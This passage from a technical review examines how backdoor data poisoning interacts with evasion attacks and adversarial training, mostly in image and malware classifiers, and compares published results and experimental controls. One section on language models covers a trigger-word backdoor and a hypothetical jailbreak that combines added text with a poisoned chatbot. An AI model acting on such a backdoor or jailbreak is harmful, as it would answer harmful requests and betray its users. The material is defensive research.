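An ordinary poisoning attack would have made the same defences look safe. Mehra and colleagues first tried poison designed for ordinary training. This table shows the resulting CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on the targeted class.

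| Training method | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| With random noise added to images | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| SmoothAdv: adversarial training for smoothing | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| MACER: directly enlarges the certified radius | 87.1% | 88.5% |

The poison ruined the model's performance on the class under ordinary training but had little effect under the other three methods. The 4.5-point drop with SmoothAdv is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs, which was about 3 points in each cell. These results don't show that robust training protects against poisoning, because the attacker hadn't designed the poison to work against it.

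A smaller certified radius is weaker evidence than a successful evasion attack, because the network may still resist attacks outside the proven range. The average radius also counts each misclassified picture as zero, so it can fall because of ordinary errors as well as narrower majorities. To measure how poisoning interacts with evasion, a tester would run the same evasion attack at several budgets on smoothed networks trained with and without the poison, and report the certified radii of correctly classified pictures separately.

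### Evasion attacks on a network with a backdoor

A backdoor can change which wrong label an evasion attack produces. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks with and without backdoors, counting any wrong label as a success. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the adversarial examples made against a clean network were spread almost evenly over the labels. When the network had a backdoor, more than 40% of them received the backdoor's target label, although the attack did not use the trigger. The same tendency appeared with several kinds of trigger, under both the L2 and L∞ norms, and with both projected gradient descent and Carlini & Wagner attacks.

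These adversarial examples also resembled triggered pictures inside the network. Niu and colleagues compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer, just before the network chooses a label. On CIFAR-10, the distance from an adversarial example to the triggered version of the same picture was between 0.75 and 0.97, depending on the backdoor. The distance to an adversarial example made against a clean network was between 1.60 and 2.64. On traffic signs, the two distances were sometimes much closer, such as 0.87 and 1.18 for a simple patch trigger.

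This is probably because training on the trigger creates an easy route to the attacker's label, and an evasion attack exploits such routes. Niu and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, with a lower bound on how much of the evasion attack's change must point in the trigger's direction. However strong the poison, this bound never exceeds 38% of the change's length. That is far more than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee a close match to the trigger.

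An evasion attacker who doesn't know about the yellow square might therefore make the road-sign network label many stop signs as "speed limit 80". The company should record which wrong labels appear as well as how many. The share of errors going to each label doesn't show whether a network with a backdoor is easier to fool, because most of its errors could go to one label even if it makes fewer errors than a clean network under the same attack budget.

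Niu and colleagues use the resemblance as a defence. They make adversarial examples against the poisoned network, label them correctly, and retrain the network on them. Because the network responds to these pictures much as it does to triggered ones, the retraining breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A second round of retraining on unaltered pictures restores accuracy.

The full defence repeats this and averages the networks from successive rounds. It treats pictures on which the averaged and original networks disagree as likely poison, and uses a separate filter to look for more. It then trains the network to unlearn these pictures' labels. As the backdoor fades, the adversarial examples stop resembling the trigger and the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training.

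This table shows the backdoors' success rates on CIFAR-10. The simplified defence does the two rounds of retraining once and uses the same clean pictures as plain retraining, about 5% of the training set. The full defence uses 10% of the training set, some of it poisoned.

| Trigger | No defence | Plain retraining | Simplified defence | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
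| Blended image | 100% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stripes | 99.0% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Pattern that varies by picture | 99.2% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Warping | 99.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The third column shows the kind of control that the German X-ray experiments lacked. Retraining on clean pictures removed most of each backdoor, and the adversarial examples removed most of what remained. Clean accuracy was about 94% to 95% before the full defence and at least 92% after it.

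Niu and colleagues also report that their defence is competitive with leading defences against evasion. But they measure how often triggers succeed separately from robust accuracy, and neither measure covers images with both a trigger and an evasion attack.

### When a strong backdoor goes with weaker evasion

Other evidence suggests that a backdoor can make evasion harder. One of the joint studies in the survey by Cinà and colleagues found that evasion was less successful where backdoors worked well. A network's answers to triggered pictures are unusually stable, which could explain this.

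The two sets of findings can both be true because they can concern different pictures. The network labels a plain stop sign "stop", and the backdoor may make it easier for an evasion attack to change that label to "speed limit 80". The network labels a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit 80", and that label is hard to change. A small change to the picture could well succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

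Success is also hard to define for the second picture. The network already misreads it, so the usual measure, a wrong label, is met before the evasion attack begins. The tester should record whether the attack restores "stop", produces a third label or leaves the attacker's label in place.

A pattern across many networks may arise because some training choice helps backdoors and hinders evasion, without either attack affecting the other. To rule this out, the tester has to keep the training method fixed and change only the poison. The German study found that poisoned networks were easier to evade, but those networks also had extra retraining, so the poison may not be the cause. A backdoor test that could show whether one attack affects the other needs eight conditions: clean and poisoned networks, each tested on pictures with and without the trigger, before and after an evasion attack.

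### Several backdoors in one training set

If strangers can poison a training set, more than one of them may do so. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 and six into a traffic-sign dataset. Each backdoor had its own trigger and target label, and no picture contained two triggers. The network learned all of the backdoors fairly well, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly.

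The most striking result was for a backdoor triggered by a single pixel in the corner. On traffic signs, the network didn't learn this backdoor when it was the only one, but with the other five present, its success rate was over 90%.

That looks like a very large reinforcing interaction, but one cell is missing. To fill it, the tester would need to train a network on only the other five poisons and test it on signs with the single pixel. The success rate would probably be close to zero, since the other backdoors lead to other labels. If so, the interaction accounts for almost all of the 90 points.

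The cause is less clear. Alex and colleagues kept each attack at full strength when they combined them, so the single-pixel attack didn't have more poisoned pictures of its own, but the total poison grew to about 10% of the training set. The extra poison may have changed training in some general way. A tester could check this by replacing the other backdoors' pictures with the same number of pictures that have wrong labels and no trigger. Another backdoor used a small patch in the corner, and learning it may have made the network attend to that area. Removing the other backdoors one at a time would test this.

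The combination also defeated existing defences. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds the smallest pattern that switches pictures to each label and flags any label whose pattern is much smaller than the median. In the CIFAR-10 test, seven of the ten labels had backdoors, so the median could come from a poisoned label. That can't explain every failure, because the defences also did badly on traffic signs, where only six of 43 labels had backdoors. The best existing defence on CIFAR-10 still left three backdoors working almost perfectly.

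BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, filters training pictures by how the network learns them. It trains the network for 30 epochs and records the loss, a measure of error, on every picture after each epoch. Some poisoned pictures are unusually easy to learn and others unusually hard. For each picture, BaDLoss calculates the average distance between its loss record and the 50 nearest records from a set of 250 pictures known to be clean. It then discards the 40% of pictures with the largest average distances and trains a new network on the rest.

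With all the backdoors present, BaDLoss reduced their average success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on traffic signs. The averages for the other defences were 64.48% and 84.28%. Alex and colleagues chose BaDLoss's settings on CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on the traffic signs, which makes the second result more convincing. BaDLoss handled one backdoor on each set of images less well, which can't be seen from the averages.

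The defence also throws away a lot of good data. Only 8% to 10% of the pictures were poisoned, so at least three-quarters of those it discarded were clean. Clean accuracy fell only a little, but the traffic-sign set has far more examples of some signs than of others, so overall accuracy could stay high even if accuracy on rare signs fell. A company using BaDLoss should check accuracy for each kind of sign.

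### One change used for evasion and poisoning

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) also compares the two attacks, using a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The drift detector picks out programs unlike those in the training data, and human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual each month. The attacker therefore needs a program that the classifier labels harmless and that ranks outside those 500.

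Yang and colleagues found a single change that they could make to any malicious program without breaking it. In the evasion test, they gave malware with this change to a clean classifier. In the poisoning test, they also made the change to correctly labelled harmless programs in the training data, so that it became a backdoor trigger. Because both tests use the same change, their results could be compared, but the study doesn't do this.

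The attacker designs the change on a substitute model. The table gives the share of altered malware that the classifier labelled harmless, for two of the study's substitutes, an ordinary classifier and a small autoencoder. Bodmas is a set of Windows programs and Androzoo is a set of Android apps.

| Data and limit on the change | Substitute | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier | Difference (points) |
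|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 | classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% | +7.8 |
| Bodmas, 0.5 | classifier | 97.6% | 99.9% | +2.3 |
| Bodmas, 0.25 | autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% | −4.8 |
| Bodmas, 0.5 | autoencoder | 92.5% | 84.7% | −7.8 |
| Androzoo, 50 features | classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% | +15.7 |
| Androzoo, 50 features | autoencoder | 72.2% | 87.3% | +15.1 |

Poisoning made the change more effective on the Android apps. On the Windows programs, it made a change designed on a classifier more effective and one designed on the small autoencoder less effective. The largest fall, 7.8 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures are averages over 30 runs, and the fall is about five standard errors if the poisoned runs varied as much as the clean ones.

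We can't yet treat these differences as interactions, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned classifier passed unaltered malware. If poisoning had no effect on that rate, each difference in the table would equal the additive interaction. If the poisoned classifier also missed 5 points more of the unaltered malware, the first figure would fall from +7.8 to +2.8. The poisoned classifier also had extra training data, so a proper control would add the same harmless programs in their original form.

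The drift detector results show that an attacker can overdo either attack. Against CADE, one of the two detectors, changing the programs more could reduce the attack's overall success because they no longer looked like anything in the training data. Adding more poison sometimes reduced success against both detectors when they relied on an autoencoder.

Yang and colleagues attribute the second effect to crowding. An autoencoder has to keep programs distinct enough to rebuild them, so when many poisoned programs fill the region for harmless software, the autoencoder moves some of them out. In one setting, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance between triggered malware and the centre of that region from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder as the detector, the distance stayed at about 0.6, so the explanation may apply only when space is limited.

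The attack that does the most damage to the classifier alone may work poorly against the classifier and detector together, so a tester who uses only the largest attack budgets can miss the most harmful combination of poisoning and evasion.

### The missing test on language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how poisoned training and evasion interact in a language model. *Amulet* covers part of such a test with its film-review experiment, which measured how often the trigger word "cf" worked with different amounts of poison. Someone could complete the test by running an evasion attack on reviews without "cf", for example by swapping words for synonyms until the label changes, and comparing how often it succeeds on the clean and poisoned models.

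For a chatbot, the evasion attack might be added text that gets the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Suppose a clean model answers 2% of such requests without the text and 20% with it, while a poisoned model answers 5% without it and 50% with it. The additive interaction is 50 − 20 − 5 + 2 = 27 percentage points, where a positive value means the two attacks together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

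As with the X-ray networks, the clean model would need the same amount of further training as the poisoned one, but on the untampered version of the data. The tester should also search for the added text separately on each model. If the searches on the poisoned model keep finding text that resembles the trigger, that would parallel what Niu and colleagues saw in images.

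## Testing adversarial training on poisoned data

A company that uses adversarial training against evasion still trains on the photographs it has collected, including any poisoned ones. In some experiments, adversarial training makes a backdoor work several times as often, while in others it removes the backdoor almost completely. The German X-ray comparison described earlier was inconclusive. Much of the variation in results comes from the kind of poison and the training budget.

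### Where poison enters the training objective

If the training set consists of clean photographs $C$ and poisoned photographs $P$, the objective of adversarial training splits into two sums:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{(x,y) \in C} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + \sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) \in P} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta), \tilde{y}\big) \Big]$$

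The poisoner chooses the picture $\tilde{x}$ and sometimes its label $\tilde{y}$. Adversarial training then pushes the network to give the label $\tilde{y}$ to every picture within distance ε of $\tilde{x}$.

Suppose the poisoner adds a faint trigger to a stop sign and labels it "speed limit 80". If the trigger changes the picture by less than ε, the first sum covers the triggered sign with the label "stop". The second sum gives the same picture the label "speed limit 80", so no network can fit both. If clean stop signs far outnumber poisoned ones, the network does better by answering "stop" and misclassifying some poisoned signs.

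A bright sticker avoids this conflict. It might raise a pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.9, and with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the search can then move that pixel only between 0.87 and 0.93. No perturbation tried in training removes the sticker, so the network can still learn to connect it with the attacker's label.

Clean-label poisoning avoids the conflict in another way. A speed-limit sign with a sticker is still a speed-limit sign, so the label is the same in both sums. The network can classify the sign without the sticker, but it may come to rely on the sticker anyway.

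### Evidence that it strengthens backdoors

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned pictures, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom-right corner, added only to pictures of the target class, which kept their correct labels.

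| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

A network trained without the poison would also give the target label to a few pictures with stickers, and the published tables don't show how many. These mistakes are unlikely to explain the differences. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 20.7% of ordinary pictures wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, only about 2% of pictures would receive the target label by mistake.

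Weng and colleagues say they poisoned 5% of training examples, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a single class can't supply 5% of the whole set. They probably mean 5% of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 would be 0.5% of all training images. Anyone repeating the experiment should report both figures.

Weng and colleagues found the effect in most variations they tested, including wider networks, the L2 norm and one-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, however, the one-step method raised backdoor success only from 3.9% to 18.8%. Training networks to have a certified radius also raised backdoor success, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST.

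To find the cause, Weng and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can recognise. Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so it relies on bolder ones. A sticker that appears on only one class of pictures is bold and predicts the label well.

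Some of their results don't fit this explanation neatly. They tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they describe as non-robust from a human perspective, and adversarial training still raised the trigger's success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Adding denoising layers to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised the sticker's success from 64.1% to 99.6% without improving robust accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training with those layers gave 90.6% robust accuracy and 20.8% backdoor success, close to the 17.2% for ordinary training. Backdoor success and robust accuracy can therefore change separately, which weakens the claim of a general trade-off.

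The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) favours a narrower claim. It suggests that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, which makes them more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the class label. This fits the main experiment better, since every poisoned picture had the correct label.

Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes some backdoor defences fail and others work better. One defence filters out training pictures that produce unusual activity inside a network. On ImageNet, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.1% to 0.1% with ordinary training, but only from 65.4% to 58.7% with adversarial training. Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for triggers, worked better with adversarial training. After the networks were retrained to remove a complex trigger it had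 found, the backdoor's success rate was 4.0% with adversarial training and 39.8% with ordinary training.

However, the ordinary networks in these comparisons were trained on poison with false labels, and the adversarially trained ones on poison with correct labels. The filter may have failed because correctly labelled poison stands out less, whatever the training method. Two more networks would separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method: an ordinary one with correctly labelled poison and an adversarially trained one with falsely labelled poison.

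### Evidence that it protects against poison

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied a different threat, in which an attacker makes a small change to every training picture but keeps the labels correct, aiming to lower accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Such changes can badly mislead a network. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) explains that a picture of a dog containing faint features of a cat can teach the network to connect those features with the label "dog", so that it misclassifies real cats.

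Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training limits this damage. If $\tilde{x}$ is a poisoned picture and $x$ is the original, at most ε away, then

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), y\big) \le \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f(\tilde{x}+\delta), y\big)$$

The search around a poisoned picture could reach the original by undoing the poisoner's change, so the network's adversarial loss on the poisoned picture is at least its loss on the original. Averaged over all pictures, its loss on clean data therefore can't exceed its adversarial loss on the poisoned data, which adversarial training minimises. The proof works for any classifier and any measure of distance, but it requires correct labels and a training budget at least as large as the poisoner's. The bound is of little use if the adversarial loss stays high.

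The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. Both the poisoner and adversarial training had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Change to the training pictures | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Towards a wrong class, made for each picture | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Towards the correct class, made for each picture | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
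| Towards a wrong class, same change for the whole class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Towards the correct class, same change for the whole class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| Random pattern, one for each class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

The noise was no larger than the adversarial perturbations, so its small effect shows that searching for harmful perturbations matters, not just the variety they add. Adversarial training loses 9.4 points on clean data but gains 77.0 points on data with class-wide changes towards a wrong class. The additive interaction is −86.4 points, so the defence and the poison strongly offset each other.

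A training budget smaller than the poisoner's can sometimes be enough. In another experiment, where the poisoner had an L2 budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 against the class-wide changes made with a classifier and about 0.25 against changes made for each picture. A training budget of about 0.1 removed most of the effect of the random patterns. Larger budgets slightly reduced accuracy.

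Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, reach a similar conclusion for backdoors with false labels. They prove that, with enough data, a company can either learn a network that resists the backdoor or discover that the training set is poisoned. The proof assumes the company can find the network with the lowest error under attack and knows a set of possible changes that includes the trigger. If even the best network has high error under attack, some training examples must contradict each other.

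The experiment used MNIST, with a faint "X" as the trigger and a limit of 0.3 on both the trigger and the training perturbations. The robust training error in the table is the share of sampled training pictures that the network misclassifies under an evasion attack. The last column is a rough prediction that assumes the adversarially trained network misclassifies all the poisoned pictures and 9% of the others.

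| Poisoned share | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The backdoor worked perfectly after ordinary training and hardly at all after adversarial training. Robust training error also rose with the amount of poison, roughly as predicted, so the company can treat a high error as a possible sign of poisoning.

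A rise in error is a weak warning when few of the pictures are poisoned. By the same calculation, poisoning 0.5% of them would raise the error by less than half a percentage point, while Manoj and Blum put the sampling error of their estimate at about two points. The company would also need to know what error to expect from clean data.

### Why the results differ

Both MNIST experiments used a training budget of 0.3 under L∞, so their opposite results don't come from a difference in budget. Manoj and Blum used false labels and a faint trigger within the training budget, while Weng and colleagues used correct labels and a sticker. Only Manoj and Blum's combination creates the conflict between the two sums in the objective.

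Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the trigger and the type of adversarial training more systematically. One type, spatial adversarial training, distorts the shape of a sticker by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with random perturbations chosen to give similar clean accuracy.

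| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Sticker | spatial adversarial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Sticker | random movement of pixels | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Image blended over the picture | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Image blended over the picture | L∞ adversarial, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Image blended over the picture | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

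Each type of training failed against the other trigger. Spatial training left the blended image's success rate at about 80%, and L∞ training did little against the sticker, even when the poisoned pictures had false labels. Even with false labels, therefore, adversarial training removes a backdoor only if the perturbations used in training disrupt the trigger.

Gao and colleagues found that the perturbation budget also mattered. When the stickers were on correctly labelled images, L∞ adversarial training at 12/255 left backdoor success at 100%, but training at 16/255 reduced it almost to zero. Clean accuracy at the larger budget was only about 70%. They concluded that Weng and colleagues had overlooked this effect.

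However, Weng and colleagues tested a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor still succeeded every time. The two groups used different networks and stickers, and possibly different amounts of poison, and any of these differences could have changed the budget at which the backdoor fails. A company shouldn't treat 16/255 as a safe setting.

Since a company won't know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined spatial training with L∞ training at a small budget of 2/255. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average backdoor success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points. These comparisons don't include robust accuracy, so they don't show whether the combination still protects against evasion at the usual budget of 8/255.

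Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using correctly labelled poison designed to work against L∞ adversarial training, but it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The same method was also weak against ordinary training, with success rates of 1.7%, 25.1% and 48.7% as they allowed larger changes. They suggest that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method, so a better attacker might still succeed.

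Theory doesn't establish a general trade-off either. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024) prove that almost every classification task allows a backdoor-based watermark, a defence against adversarial examples, or both. The watermark lets a model's owner recognise a stolen copy, and a thief can't remove it without a lot of computation. The exceptions are tasks with a transferable attack, in which an attacker can efficiently produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with limited computing power. The theorem is about what is possible for a task, so it can't be used to predict whether adversarial training will strengthen a particular backdoor.

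### When the training budget is too small

The 2021 proof by Tao and colleagues covers accuracy on unaltered images. A company that uses adversarial training also wants its network to resist evasion attacks, which requires training with a larger perturbation budget.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, show why with a simple model. Suppose a weak feature has an average value of 0.1 in stop signs and −0.1 in speed-limit signs. An evasion attacker with a budget of 0.2 can push a stop sign's value from 0.1 to −0.1, so a robust network should ignore this feature. The poisoner, also with a budget of 0.2, raises the average to 0.3 in the training pictures of stop signs and lowers it to −0.3 in those of speed-limit signs.

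Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 can reduce the feature's value only from 0.3 to 0.1, which still points to "stop", so the network learns to use the feature. Real stop signs still have a value of 0.1, and the evasion attacker can push it to −0.1 as before. In this example, training needs a budget of 0.3 to make the feature useless.

In general, the poisoner moves a picture by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{poison}}$, and the evasion attacker moves the original by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$. The distance between the poisoned training picture and the attacked test picture is then at most

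$$\|(x+\delta) - \tilde{x}\| \le \|\delta\| + \|x-\tilde{x}\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon_{\text{poison}}$$

A training budget as large as this sum covers both changes. When both budgets are ε, Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε is enough, though a smaller one may work. The guarantee is useful only if training achieves a low loss.

They tested the idea by strengthening weak features in every CIFAR-10 training image, with changes of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, also with changes of up to 8/255.

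| Training pictures | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

At the usual budget, the poison lowered robust accuracy by 11.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 5.9. A company that checked only clean accuracy would think its network had improved. The larger budget restored robust accuracy, but the table would need a row for clean pictures at a budget of 14/255 to show how much harm the poison still does at that budget.

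The attack needs control of most of the training data. With 80% of the pictures left clean, robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 50.6%, the same as with no poison. With 20% left clean it was 43.7%, and with none left clean it was 37.6%. Someone who posts a few photographs online couldn't do much damage this way. The risk is greater if the company takes a whole dataset from one source. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that alters its data before releasing it so that competitors can't build robust models.

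Other poisons reduce even the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. The attack in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) targets adversarial training directly and also worked against two variants, TRADES and MART. Wen and colleagues' EntF attack (2023) aims to make different classes look alike inside the network. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), one version pushes each training picture away from the centre of its own class, and another pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

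According to the survey, EntF challenges the consensus that poison can do little harm to adversarial training when the training budget is at least as large as the poison's. This doesn't contradict the 2021 proof, which limits the loss on clean pictures based on the loss during training. If the poison makes the classes hard to separate under attack, the training loss stays high, so the limit allows a high loss on clean pictures too.

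Surveys of these poisons now often treat them as protection, because people can alter their own pictures to stop others from training on them. The 2025 survey describes newer methods for protecting data and for defeating that protection. One method, DH, hides whole images in the data, because common ways of varying training pictures can easily disrupt faint noise. Another study, PUE, found that slightly changing the weights of a network trained on protected data can restore much of its performance. A tester who treats such data as poison should therefore check whether the network still performs poorly after small changes to its weights.

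Defenders can also adapt adversarial training to the poison. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), by Geiping and colleagues, proposes generating poisons during training and using them instead of evasion examples, and reports success against several poisoning attacks. The paper suggests that the method could extend to future attacks, but this remains unproven because the work predates EntF and the 2022 attack by Tao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues describe the method's performance against backdoors as unsatisfactory. A new comparison would have to include poisons designed with knowledge of this defence.

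### Controls for a new test

A test of adversarial training needs the usual four networks for each random seed: ordinary and adversarial training, each on the poisoned data and on the same data with the poisoner's changes undone. For a backdoor, the tester should put the trigger on test pictures from other classes and record how often all four networks give the target label. If $S$ is that share, the interaction is

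$$I = \big(S_{\text{adv, poisoned}} - S_{\text{adv, clean}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{ord, poisoned}} - S_{\text{ord, clean}}\big)$$

A positive I means that adversarial training makes the poison more effective. For example, suppose a backdoor succeeds 60% of the time with ordinary training and 80% with adversarial training. If the corresponding networks trained on clean data give the target label 1% and 5% of the time, I is 75 − 59 = 16 points, rather than the raw difference of 20.

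The tester should also measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Comparing the adversarially trained network with one trained with random perturbations, matched on clean accuracy, would show whether the adversarial search itself makes a difference. The tester should let the poisoner redesign the poison for each training method.

The tester should try faint and bold triggers on the same kind of network, each with correct and with false labels, to separate the effect of labels from that of trigger size. The experiments above don't make this comparison for a faint trigger with correct labels. The training budgets should range from zero to at least the sum of the poison and evasion budgets, since backdoor success can rise and then fall as the training budget grows.

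| Poison | Adversarial training | Result so far | Extra control for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, correct labels | L∞ or L2, usual budgets | backdoor success rose (Weng and colleagues) | the same sticker with false labels |
| Sticker | spatial | success fell to 3% (Gao and colleagues) | robust accuracy under L∞ |
| Faint trigger, false labels | L∞, budget at least as large as the trigger | success fell to 5% or less (Manoj and Blum) | less than 1% poison |
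| Blended image, false labels | L∞, 4/255 | success fell to 5% (Gao and colleagues) | several strengths of blending, measured under L∞ |
| Small changes to all pictures, to lower clean accuracy | same budget as the poison | most accuracy recovered (Tao and colleagues, 2021) | poison designed against adversarial training, such as EntF |
| Small changes to all pictures, to lower robust accuracy | same budget as the poison | robust accuracy fell and clean accuracy rose (Tao and colleagues, 2022) | clean data with the larger training budget |

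## Testing a defence against other perturbation norms

A company that uses adversarial training has to choose a norm and a budget, but an attacker can ignore both. If the company trains its road-sign network to resist small changes to every pixel, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels instead. The company can test whether the network resists these changes without training another network.

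### Three budgets that only partly overlap

Most experiments with several norms use CIFAR-10. Its images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so each is described by 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are 8/255 under L∞, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1. This table shows how large a change within each budget can be in the other norms.

| Budget | Largest L∞ size | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
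|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

An L∞ attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 attacker who changes only one value can alter it by about 127 of its 255 levels, 16 times what the L∞ budget allows. An L1 attacker can switch 12 values from one extreme to the other. Each budget allows changes that the others don't, so resisting one of these attackers doesn't guarantee resisting the others.

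Some robustness does carry over between norms, as in the German X-ray test, where L∞ training still helped under L2. Croce and Hein (2021) measured this carry-over on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. Each row below shows a ResNet-18 adversarially trained under a single norm.

| Norm used in training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
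|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |

L∞ training gives considerable robustness under L2 but almost none under L1, so a tester who tried only L∞ and L2 would miss the weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer tests. Across ten models from RobustBench, accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to L∞-trained models.

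### Union accuracy and the average

The last two columns of the table show average accuracy and union accuracy, which measure robustness to different kinds of attacker. Suppose that 50 of 100 pictures survive an L∞ attack, 60 survive an L2 attack, and 40 survive both when the tester tries each attack separately. The average accuracy is then 55% and the union accuracy is 40%. The average is the accuracy against a mixture of attackers, half of whom always use L∞ and half L2, while union accuracy is the accuracy against one attacker who tries both on every picture and uses whichever works.

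The tester can't calculate the union score from the two separate scores. Scores of 50 and 60 could give a union score anywhere from 10 to 50, depending on how much the two sets of surviving pictures overlap, so the tester has to record the result for each picture.

The two measures can also rank defences differently. Croce and Hein trained one network on a randomly chosen norm for each batch of pictures, and another on the worst of three norms for each picture. The network trained on random norms had the better average (54.2% against 53.4%) but the worse union (40.4% against 44.0%).

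Adding attacks can lower union accuracy but never raise it. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It found progress in average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst case. The worst-case result depends heavily on the strongest settings tested, so a union figure means little without a list of the attacks and budgets used.

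### Why resisting one norm can weaken another

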